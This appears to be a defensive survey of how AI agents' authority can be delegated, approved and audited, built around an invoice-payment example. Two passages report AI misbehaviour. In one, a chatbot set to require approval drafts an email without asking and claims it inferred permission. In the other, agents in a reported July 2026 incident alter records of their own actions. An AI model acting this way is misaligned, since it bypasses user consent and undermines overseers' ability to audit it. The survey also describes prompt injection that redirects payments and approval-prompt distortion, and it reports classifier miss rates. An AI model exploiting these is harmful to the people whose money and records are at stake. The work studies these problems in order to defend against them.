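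South notes that token exchange keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler, but adds a delay at every step. It works best where everyone trusts the same server, as in a single company.

Transaction tokens address a related problem inside a company. A request from outside may pass through a dozen internal services, and the later ones may have no information about who started it. The system that first receives the request creates a token, a short-lived signed record of who made the request and what it is for, and the internal services pass it along. NIST describes the specification as an effort to carry such details along chains of people and agents, so that authority shrinks as they delegate it. The company's systems accept one another's signatures, but an outside bank has no reason to, so it needs separate evidence.

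Capability tokens let an agent narrow its authority without contacting a server. The best-known kind, the macaroon, relies on a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. Write *H*(*key*, *text*) for this fingerprint. The bank keeps a secret key *k* and issues token 731 with the code

*c*₀ = *H*(*k*, "token 731").

The officer's agent adds a condition, using the current code as the key for the next one:

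*c*₁ = *H*(*c*₀, "at most 4,800 euros").

It passes on the token, the condition and *c*₁, but not *c*₀. The payment agent can add another condition in the same way:

*c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁, "only to this supplier's account").

The bank knows *k*, so it can recompute all three codes and compare the last one with the code it receives. To remove the 4,800-euro limit, the payment agent would need *c*₀, which nobody knows a practical way to compute from *c*₁. Each holder can therefore narrow the authority but not widen it.

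Macaroons are weaker as evidence of who did what. Their conditions do not show which agent added them unless someone writes that into the text. Anyone who can check a macaroon must know *k*, so they could also have forged it. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one.

Revocation is harder with both formats. South explains that if the officer withdraws the first agent's permission, there is no clear way to alert every service that might receive a copy further down the chain. Short expiry times and limits on use reduce the damage.

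Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons why, in April 2026, services still could not trace a long chain of agents back to the person who started it. No widely used token format carries a chain of delegations that every service can verify, and services don't describe permissions in the same words. A bank may be unable to tell whether one company's "supplier payments" permission allows less than another's "treasury access", so its software can't automatically reject a step in which an agent passes on more authority than it was given.

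If agents from three companies handle the invoice, their logs may also be hard to combine, because no standard ensures that they use compatible formats or refer to one another. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4 percent of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents. A draft before the IETF, known as AIMS, is meant to fill part of this gap, but its security section was still a placeholder.

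Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández cite a 2026 design by Prakash for delegation tokens that took less than a millisecond to verify, so speed does not seem to be the main obstacle. Companies would still have to adopt the same format and agree on what the permissions mean.

Older software can also break the chain. South describes gateways that exchange a detailed agent token for the simple key that an older service requires. The agent can then use the service, but the service never receives the officer's name, so an investigator would have to rely on the gateway's log to identify the officer.

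A chain of delegation may also start with several people. An agent in an accounting team's chat channel might take instructions from an officer, a manager and an intern, who all have different permissions. OAuth was built for one user at a time, and South found no widely used protocol for an agent that several people share.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. The agent's software connects to an MCP server, which might offer one tool for looking up invoices and another for making payments. According to South, the first design had no authentication, and the developers later chose OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth 2.0.

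Authorization is optional in the protocol's November 2025 version. If a server uses it, the agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. The server must also not forward the agent's token to the bank. These rules stop a careless or malicious server from reusing the officer's permission elsewhere.

The MCP server therefore needs a separate credential for the bank, and South notes that the protocol does not fully standardize how the server gets one. Some servers might obtain a token that names the officer, while others might use one permanent key for the whole firm. If a server uses the firm's key, the officer's delegation is recorded between the agent and the MCP server but is not passed on to the bank with the payment.

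To make connecting easy, the protocol also allowed any software to register itself with a server and receive an ID. South objects that such an ID doesn't identify an accountable person or company. In the November 2025 version, the preferred ID is a web address where the software's developer publishes a description of it. An investigator can then at least find out who controls that address.

Otsuka and colleagues find that an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it, with no separate check for each. An agent that logged in to look up an invoice could also make a payment. They add that a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or rule that permitted it, and that the tools keep separate logs. To reconstruct the payment, an investigator would have to match times and amounts across those logs. A firm can reduce the risk of unauthorized payments by putting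 the payment tool on its own server and requiring a separate, narrow token for it.

### Signed payment mandates

With an OAuth token, the authorization server attests that the user consented. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead has the user sign a "mandate", a digital record of the instruction. South describes two kinds, as of October 2025. If the officer asks an agent to find printer paper for under 200 euros, they sign an Intent Mandate. Once the agent has found an offer, they sign a Cart Mandate for that purchase. The merchant can later show that the officer's key was used to approve that paper at that price.

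The evidence is weaker when the officer wants the agent to buy without asking again. AP2 lets the agent create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The officer has then signed the conditions but has not seen the purchase. Anyone can see the breach if the limit was "under 200 euros" and the paper cost 210, but if the condition was "good-quality paper", the signatures can't show whether the purchase met it.

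Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly helps merchants recognise approved shopping agents and tell whether an agent is browsing or ready to pay. It uses the same signing standard as Web Bot Auth. The agent makes the signature, so the signature does not by itself prove what the customer approved.

### Two proposals for stronger evidence

South and colleagues propose adding the user's signature to OAuth. Their design has three tokens. The login provider signs an ID token for the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that contains the permissions, an expiry time, and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. A service that trusts the login provider can check that all three belong together.

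In a dispute between the officer and the bank, the delegation token would be better evidence than an ordinary OAuth token, because the bank could not have produced the officer's signature. The agent-ID token can also list what the agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a medical agent that can read only text, so its diagnosis leaves out a specialist's video assessment. If the token listed this limit, the patient portal could send the video to a doctor for review.

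The design depends on the officer having a signing key that the agent can't use. If the key sits unlocked on the same laptop as the agent, the agent might be able to sign its own permission. The payment service must also check each transfer against the delegation, as it would with any token.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández focus on that last check. Their proposal, first released in July 2026 and published in a journal that September, uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The agent publishes its identifier, a hash of the planned action, a one-time number and a timestamp. It then proves that it knows the secret key behind the identifier, a plan that matches the hash, and private attributes, such as a spending limit, that together with the plan satisfy the policy. A gateway could confirm that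 the payment fits the firm's rules without learning the spending limits.

In 20 runs on a desktop computer, the prototype took an average of 0.35 seconds to produce a proof and 0.31 seconds to check one, including the time to start the program. These delays would hardly matter for a supplier payment, but they could slow down an agent that needs a new proof for each of hundreds of tool calls.

Unlike a broad token, the proof is tied to one specific request. A token that names the supplier, the account and the amount is already tied to one, so in that case the proof mainly adds secrecy. Unlike an ordinary token, the proof identifies the agent but not the officer who delegated the authority, and its conditions don't require anyone to have certified the private attributes. Unless the policy also checks a signature on those attributes, a dishonest agent could claim a spending limit that nobody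 gave it.

The prototype does not tie the proof to the circumstances of the request, and the two researchers have not tested it on chains of agents. Even a complete version would show only that the request was permitted. Software could get approval to pay the supplier and then send the money elsewhere, so an investigator would also need evidence of what the software did.

### The NIST project

NIST wants to show organisations how to combine these standards. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products. In a concept paper it published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action to a person's authorization. The project's first phase covers agents within organisations, where the operator has more control. It excludes agents from untrusted outside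 sources, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations.

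On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

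NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) The page does not list a practice guide, the manual of worked examples that Booth and colleagues named as the project's final product.

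## When does human approval show that an action was authorized?

A token can record that the finance officer consented to a payment, but not whether the officer looked at the account number first. Suppose the firm's log marks the transfer of 4,800 euros as "approved". The officer may have set a rule months earlier that lets the agent pay any invoice under 5,000 euros. Or the officer may have clicked "Allow" on a prompt to get on with other work. Or the officer may have checked the supplier, the amount and the account number and decided to make this payment.

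The officer made an informed decision about this transfer only in the last case. A standing rule authorizes the transfer only if the payment meets the rule's conditions, and a click shows only that someone had a chance to object. If the log uses the same word for all of these cases, an auditor can't tell which one happened.

Sometimes no person approved the action, even though the agent was set to require approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. The request to the email tool was labeled as not requiring approval. When they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An auditor who saw only the setting would have concluded that a person had approved the draft.

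### How carefully people read prompts

NIST warns that agents which ask for permission too often cause "consent fatigue". It compares this to a known attack in which a thief floods someone's phone with login requests until they accept one. Users who get used to clicking "allow" stop reading the requests, so their approval no longer provides the non-repudiation it was meant to. The officer in our example could plausibly say they never took in the account number.

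Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent by August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and in June almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking.

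*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

But a high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 990, an approval rate of 99 percent. A reviewer who approves 93 percent at random, without reading them, has a lower approval rate but lets through about 9 of the 10 harmful requests and refuses about 69 harmless ones. To judge a reviewer, one has to know how many harmful requests they stopped.

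Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

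These testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automatic check. Still, the drop during sessions is consistent with NIST's warning.

More approval prompts can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can have a worse outcome than one that sends five, because each request uses up some attention. In comments to the US government, Anthropic and Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

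A firm can test its own reviewers much as Anthropic did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. In the invoice example, the firm could occasionally include a dummy invoice with a wrong account number. An auditor who knew that the officer had caught 9 of the last 10 dummies would have good reason to take the officer's approvals of real invoices seriously.

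In most studies of people working alongside a compromised or error-prone agent, the people missed many of the problems. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6 percent noticed the attack. Technical experts were sometimes easier to fool, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, 39 people and six agents worked through 234 web pages with hidden traps, and the people also fell for many of the traps.

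Human oversight helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 16 types of manipulative web design, such as pages that steer visitors into unwanted choices. Oversight made agents better at avoiding these designs, even though people on their own often gave in to them out of habit.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Better approval prompts can reduce mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into the file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by finding out how the agent made the file.

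They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
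| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The extra benefit of the summary sentence is uncertain, since the study had only 20 people per display and the estimated range includes zero. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and people have less reason to expect one.

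A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. The redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In an earlier round, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and a participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

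### Binding an approval to one action

An approval prompt that the agent writes has the same weakness as that log. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) describes attacks in which planted text distorts the prompt, so that the user approves a different action from the one they intended. The remedy is to build the prompt from the action itself. Secure signing devices follow the same principle, known as "what you see is what you sign".

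*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) pairs "trusted rendering", an accurate display, with "effect binding", which ties the approval to what happens next. A system with both could handle the invoice example as follows.

1. The agent proposes a transfer. Software that the agent cannot change stores the order and reads the payee, account number and amount directly from it.
2. The officer's phone shows those details on a screen that neither the agent nor a web page can alter.
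3. If the officer agrees, the phone computes a hash of the order and a one-time number, and signs the hash with a key that the agent cannot use.
4. Just before paying, the payment software hashes the order again and checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one digit of the account number, the check fails and the officer has to approve the new order.
5. The software marks the one-time number as used, so nobody can use the approval for another payment.

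*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check at execution. A gate converts the proposed action into a standard form, checks that the evidence for every protected detail belongs to that action, and uses up the permission before the action runs.

Irshad and colleagues built their card into a working browser agent and tested it on 24 scenarios with five AI models. Attacks succeeded 68 to 100 percent of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it. Agents using the card completed 78 percent of the legitimate tasks. The results show that the card displays the right action, but because a program stood in for the human reviewer, the test did not measure whether a tired officer would read it.

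A signature protects only the details it covers. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied payments that agents make in stablecoins, digital currencies whose value is tied to ordinary money. The parties may agree on the merchant, the order, the amount and the intermediary that submits the payment, but the currency's software enforces only the details that the user's wallet signs. Of the 26,653 authorizations sampled, 98.7 percent used a method that let anyone holding the signature submit the payment.

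Mandatelock, a system by You and colleagues, ties the payment to the full order by building the order's terms into the one-time number that the wallet signs. It rejected all 10,800 altered orders in tests. It relies on a signer that the user can trust, because a compromised wallet could show one order and sign another.

With a bound approval, the firm can show a court that the officer's key was used to approve a payment of 4,800 euros to this specific account. But the account may still belong to the fraudster, as with a narrow token.

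### Approving plans and standing rules

A firm can ask for fewer approvals by having the officer approve a whole plan, such as "open the invoice, look up the supplier and pay the amount due". NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. People seem to look harder at plans than at individual requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. But they may have rejected many of the plans because they preferred a different approach, rather than because they had spotted a danger.

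*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of oversight with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when participants had approved a plan, but those participants were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was under way.

Approving a plan can also mean approving a payment without knowing where the money will go. In the invoice case, the officer approves the plan before the agent opens the invoice and reads the account number. A plan that specifies "the account in the supplier file" would fix this, provided the agent's software enforces it and asks for approval again if the agent departs from it.

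Users set standing rules before there is any task to judge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

One group had to allow or deny every action, and a second decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third group first wrote rules for four types of action, such as spending money, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The third group blocked the smallest share of the seven excessive actions, about 20 percentage points less than the first group.

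Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules were not too permissive, but they postponed most decisions until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. In a log, each of those 133 actions would have a rule written by the user and the same user's click approving it, even though the action was outside the task. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

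### Letting a classifier decide

Since August 2026, several Claude Code subscription plans have by default used a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's earlier description, routine actions such as reading files skip the check. For the rest, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews anything the filter flags. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person.

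The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence what it approves. It also doesn't receive the tools' output, because planted text usually enters there.

In Anthropic's first tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions, most of them harmless. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In most of these misses, its classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

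The newer version blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, none of 720 attempts to use planted text to hijack three Claude models succeeded while the classifier was on. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

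People may approve excessive actions even when a model correctly refers them for review. In Yan's study, the model sent all seven excessive actions to the participants in its group, who approved them 46 percent of the time.

A classifier may be a better safeguard than a tired reviewer, but its decision is a prediction that the user would consent. The log should therefore record that a classifier allowed the action, not that the user approved it. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that each authorization record should contain the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval the policy required. It adds that software outside the model should make and record the decision.

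### Planted text and the confused deputy

Suppose hidden text in the invoice lists a new bank account for the supplier. The agent reads it and prepares a transfer to that account. The agent has a valid token, the amount is under the officer's limit, and the officer has asked it to pay this invoice, but the officer did not choose the account.

The agent is now a confused deputy, because the fraudster uses the firm's authority by influencing what the agent reads. Ordinary programs can have this flaw too, but it is harder to avoid in an agent because a language model receives both the officer's request and the invoice as text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions.

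*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. An agent may follow an instruction that didn't come from the user, or it may follow the user's instruction with data that should not have reached the tool call. If the fraudster only replaces the account number printed on the invoice, there is no planted instruction to detect, and the agent does what the officer asked using the fraudster's number.

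A filter that scans for suspicious instructions would miss the replaced account number. Anthropic's classifier might miss it too, because it does not receive tool results and, as Anthropic acknowledges, can't always determine where the agent got a detail the user never mentioned. To catch the substitution, software has to track where the number came from.

### Tracking where a value came from

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, do this by labeling each piece of data with its source or how far the system should trust it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as using two models and a separate program. One model plans the task from the user's request and never reads untrusted material. The other reads that material but cannot use tools. The program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the firm's rules before every tool call.

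In the invoice case, the planning model might write "read the amount from the invoice, get the account from the supplier file, and pay". Text planted in the invoice can't add a step to this plan, because the model that reads the invoice has no tools and the planning model never receives the text. If the plan instead takes the account number from the invoice, the system labels the number as coming from there. A rule that allows transfers only to accounts from the supplier file would stop the payment, even if the invoice contained no planted instruction.

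CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks with planted text, and completed about as many tasks as comparable systems. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which updates the labels as the agent works and can hide selected information from the planning model. FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely, with what the paper calls a "modest loss in utility".

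This protection has drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences of various kinds and found that 33 required extra computation. Most could not handle tasks where the agent must decide what to do from what it reads, such as "deal with the requests in this email". Strictly separating planning from reading rules out much of that work. Michael and Roesner add that CaMeL and FIDES build their policies into the system, so users can't set their own.

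The labels can also miss indirect influence. If an agent writes "yes" to a supplier whenever the firm's balance is above 10,000 euros, the answer reveals something about the balance without copying the figure. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES deliberately does not track secrets that escape this way, so that it stays usable, and finds a similar gap in CaMeL. An auditor can therefore use the labels to see which data the system recorded as a source, but other data may also have influenced the action.

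Later systems return some decisions to the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, which asks users whether to override its default rules. Michael and Roesner consider this a heavy burden. *SPIDES* (2026) tracks data in agents that use a web browser, and needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task. In the same tests, SOPGuard needed only 0.22 but let more attacks through, because it checked only data that moved between websites. Another system in the tests hid planted instructions without tracking the data afterwards, and false data could still mislead it.

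The *SPIDES* tests assumed that users can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one, but the studies of real reviewers give little reason to expect this. Data tracking can still make the officer's decision easier. Instead of "Pay 4,800 euros?", the prompt could show that the account number came from the invoice and does not match the supplier file.

Suppliers sometimes change banks, and the prompt would look the same whether the change was genuine or fraudulent. To tell which it was, the officer would have to call the supplier on a number the firm already had. A log that records both the call and the signed approval shows that the officer had reason to believe the account was the supplier's.

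## How can a record of an agent's actions be protected from alteration?

The officer's signed approval and the note of the phone call help the firm only if they are intact when the supplier's reminder arrives a month later. By then a dishonest employee, an intruder or the agent itself may have rewritten the log. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, but it can't supply entries that were never made.

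### What an entry should contain

A payment log may contain little more than the line "payment executed". Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that such a line does not link the payment to the user's request, the approvals or the delegation behind it. In the guide to agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They also recommend logging the model's written reasoning, which the next section discusses.

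An entry for the invoice payment could look like this.

| Field | Content | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:14, with the time zone | The order of events |
| Agent | The firm's invoice agent, and the process that ran it | Which system acted |
| Principal | The finance officer | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Model and configuration | The model version, and a hash of the instructions and tool list | Whether someone had changed the agent's set-up |
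| Inputs | Hashes of the officer's request and the invoice, and the source of the account number | Whether the invoice now on file is the one the agent read |
| Tool call | Transfer 4,800 euros to a stated account | What the agent asked the bank to do |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the payment rules | Which rule permitted the transfer |
| Approval | The officer's signature on the hash of the order | Whether a person approved this transfer |
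| Result | "Completed", with the bank's reference number | What the bank did |

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format with many of these fields. It stores hashes of the invoice and the order instead of the documents themselves. An investigator can't read the account number from a hash, so the firm must also keep the originals somewhere safe.

Sharif's format has no standard field for the principal. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records include both the agent and the user it acted for, which would make it easier to connect the payment to the officer.

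The wording of an entry can also mislead. Sharif gives an example in which an agent transfers 500 pounds, producing six entries in 1.2 seconds. One entry records a decision to "approve" the payment, but no person took part. The format uses this type of entry for decisions the agent makes by itself. An auditor looking for the officer's consent would have to check a separate field.

The timing of the entry also matters. A log written only after the payment cannot show that anyone checked the rules beforehand. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires an entry before any payment, recording the decision to allow it, and expects another afterwards, recording the outcome. If the second entry is missing, the investigator knows to ask the bank whether the transfer went through.

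### Hash chains

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. If *r*(*i*) is the text of entry *i* and *h*(*i*) is the hash stored with it, then

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*)).

Here *H* is an ordinary hash such as SHA-256, which needs no secret key. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*(0). Suppose that entry 1 is the officer's request, entry 2 is the transfer order and entry 3 is the bank's confirmation. The log then stores

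*h*(1) = *H*(*h*(0), *r*(1))

*h*(2) = *H*(*h*(1), *r*(2))

*h*(3) = *H*(*h*(2), *r*(3)).

An auditor checks an entry by recomputing its hash from its text and the previous entry's stored hash, then comparing the result with the hash stored beside the entry. The table shows what happens if an intruder changes the account number in entry 2.

| What the intruder changes | Check of entry 1 | Check of entry 2 | Check of entry 3 | Stored *h*(3) against a copy held elsewhere |
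|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text of entry 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| The text and *h*(2) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Matches |
| The text, *h*(2) and *h*(3) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Does not match |

In the last row, the log passes all of its own checks. Anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute every later hash, even if there are a million. Removing the newest entries takes even less work, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

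The firm therefore has to give a copy of the latest hash to someone else, such as its auditor. This 64-character string protects every entry up to that point, because changing any entry would change the hash. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records this way so that even a company that issued timestamps could not backdate a document.

An employee can still alter an entry before the firm sends out the hash that covers it. If the firm sends its latest hash at midnight, the employee could change a morning payment at six in the evening and rebuild the chain, and the firm would then send the false hash. Sending the hash every minute would leave much less time for this. Sharif estimates that an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per entry, compared with about two for hashing and signing, and recommends requesting timestamps in batches.

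Signing each entry helps only if the intruder can't use the signing key. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for machines that an attacker might take over. The machine derives a new secret key after each entry and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the current key, so they can write whatever they like from then on but can't forge entries from the morning without detection.

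### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider wants to check one payment. To show that the payment's entry leads to the latest hash, the firm has to hand over every later entry as well.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The software computes *H*(*a*, *b*) and *H*(*c*, *d*), then hashes the two results together to get a single value called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the firm provides the entry, *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*). The auditor then takes these steps.

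1. Hash the entry to get *c*.
2. Combine *c* with *d* to get *H*(*c*, *d*).
3. Combine *H*(*a*, *b*) with *H*(*c*, *d*), and compare the result with a copy of the root from outside the firm.

This inclusion proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach studied such structures for logs in 2009, and *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites their result that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

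A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor kept the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The firm sends the combined hash of the four new entries. The auditor hashes the old root with this combined hash and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the auditor knows the first four entries are unchanged without having to read them. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes.

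Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google specified in 2013, uses these proofs to protect the certificates that identify websites. Public logs record the certificates, so a site's owner can look for any issued to an impostor. Logging a certificate does not verify that it is correct. Similarly, a log of agents' actions would show that the firm had recorded a particular entry, but the entry could still be false.

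The operator of a transparency log can also cheat by keeping two trees. The bank might see one that contains the real account number, while the auditor sees one with a different number. Each tree would pass inclusion and consistency checks. The bank and the auditor would discover the deception only by comparing the roots of their trees.

An outside witness can make that comparison for the bank and the auditor. The witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root it signed. If the bank and the auditor both require the witness's signature, the operator can't maintain two trees without the witness's help. Where one outside service might itself be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several services and checking that they agree.

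The firm can use a public log without publishing its payments by registering only a hash of each entry, although the registration still reveals that something happened at that time.

### Events that nobody recorded

If the agent made a second payment that never reached the log, the chain would still pass every check, and its latest hash would still match the auditor's copy.

Zhao proves that this problem is general by comparing an agent that made only the payment in its log with one that also made an unauthorized payment and left it out. The firm hands over identical entries, signatures and hashes in both cases, so no test of this material can distinguish them. An auditor therefore can't use it to establish that the agent made no unauthorized payments. Proving a violation is easier, because it takes only one authenticated payment that a complete list of permissions does not cover.

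Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Twenty-eight cases are too few to show that an outside log will always succeed, but the chain's failure was expected because software can build a valid chain over false or incomplete entries.

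*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that publishes evidence of its logs on a blockchain, guarantees the integrity of the events it records. It explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches it.

Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several processes wrote to the same log at once. The loss was 9.66 percent with two processes and 31.32 percent with eight, and no error message appeared. Some lines were also damaged, and the software skipped these silently unless it counted them separately. Hashing the surviving lines afterwards would not have revealed the loss. A firm can avoid this fault by having one component write all the entries in order. Sharif also requires the software to record the gap in the log when it restarts after a crash.

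For payments, the firm can check the log against the bank's statement, because every transfer passes through the bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same idea more widely. In their design, the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep separate records with a shared tracking number, so an auditor can match them. The services record the requests they receive rather than what the agent reports sending.

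Many actions leave no such second record. If the agent reads a customer's file on the firm's own computer, there may be no outside party with a record to compare. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the systems collude.

When logs are missing, the agents' text may still hold some evidence. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing as the model generates it. With the right key, an auditor can identify which agent wrote each part of a shared text, even after someone has removed the names and logs. The method does not reveal which agents communicated with each other, and Nian and colleagues do not regard it as a substitute for good logging.

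### Where to put the recorder

Forlini reported that agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI worked to alter the records of their own actions. An agent that can write to its log can also omit entries, and can rebuild a hash chain as easily as an intruder can. The agent must therefore not be able to control the component that writes the log.

Sharif allows agents with little or no verified identity to keep their own logs, and recommends that they declare this in the first entry. For other agents, a separate component should write the entries and sign them with its own key. That component could be a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, a separate program beside the agent, or an outside monitoring system.

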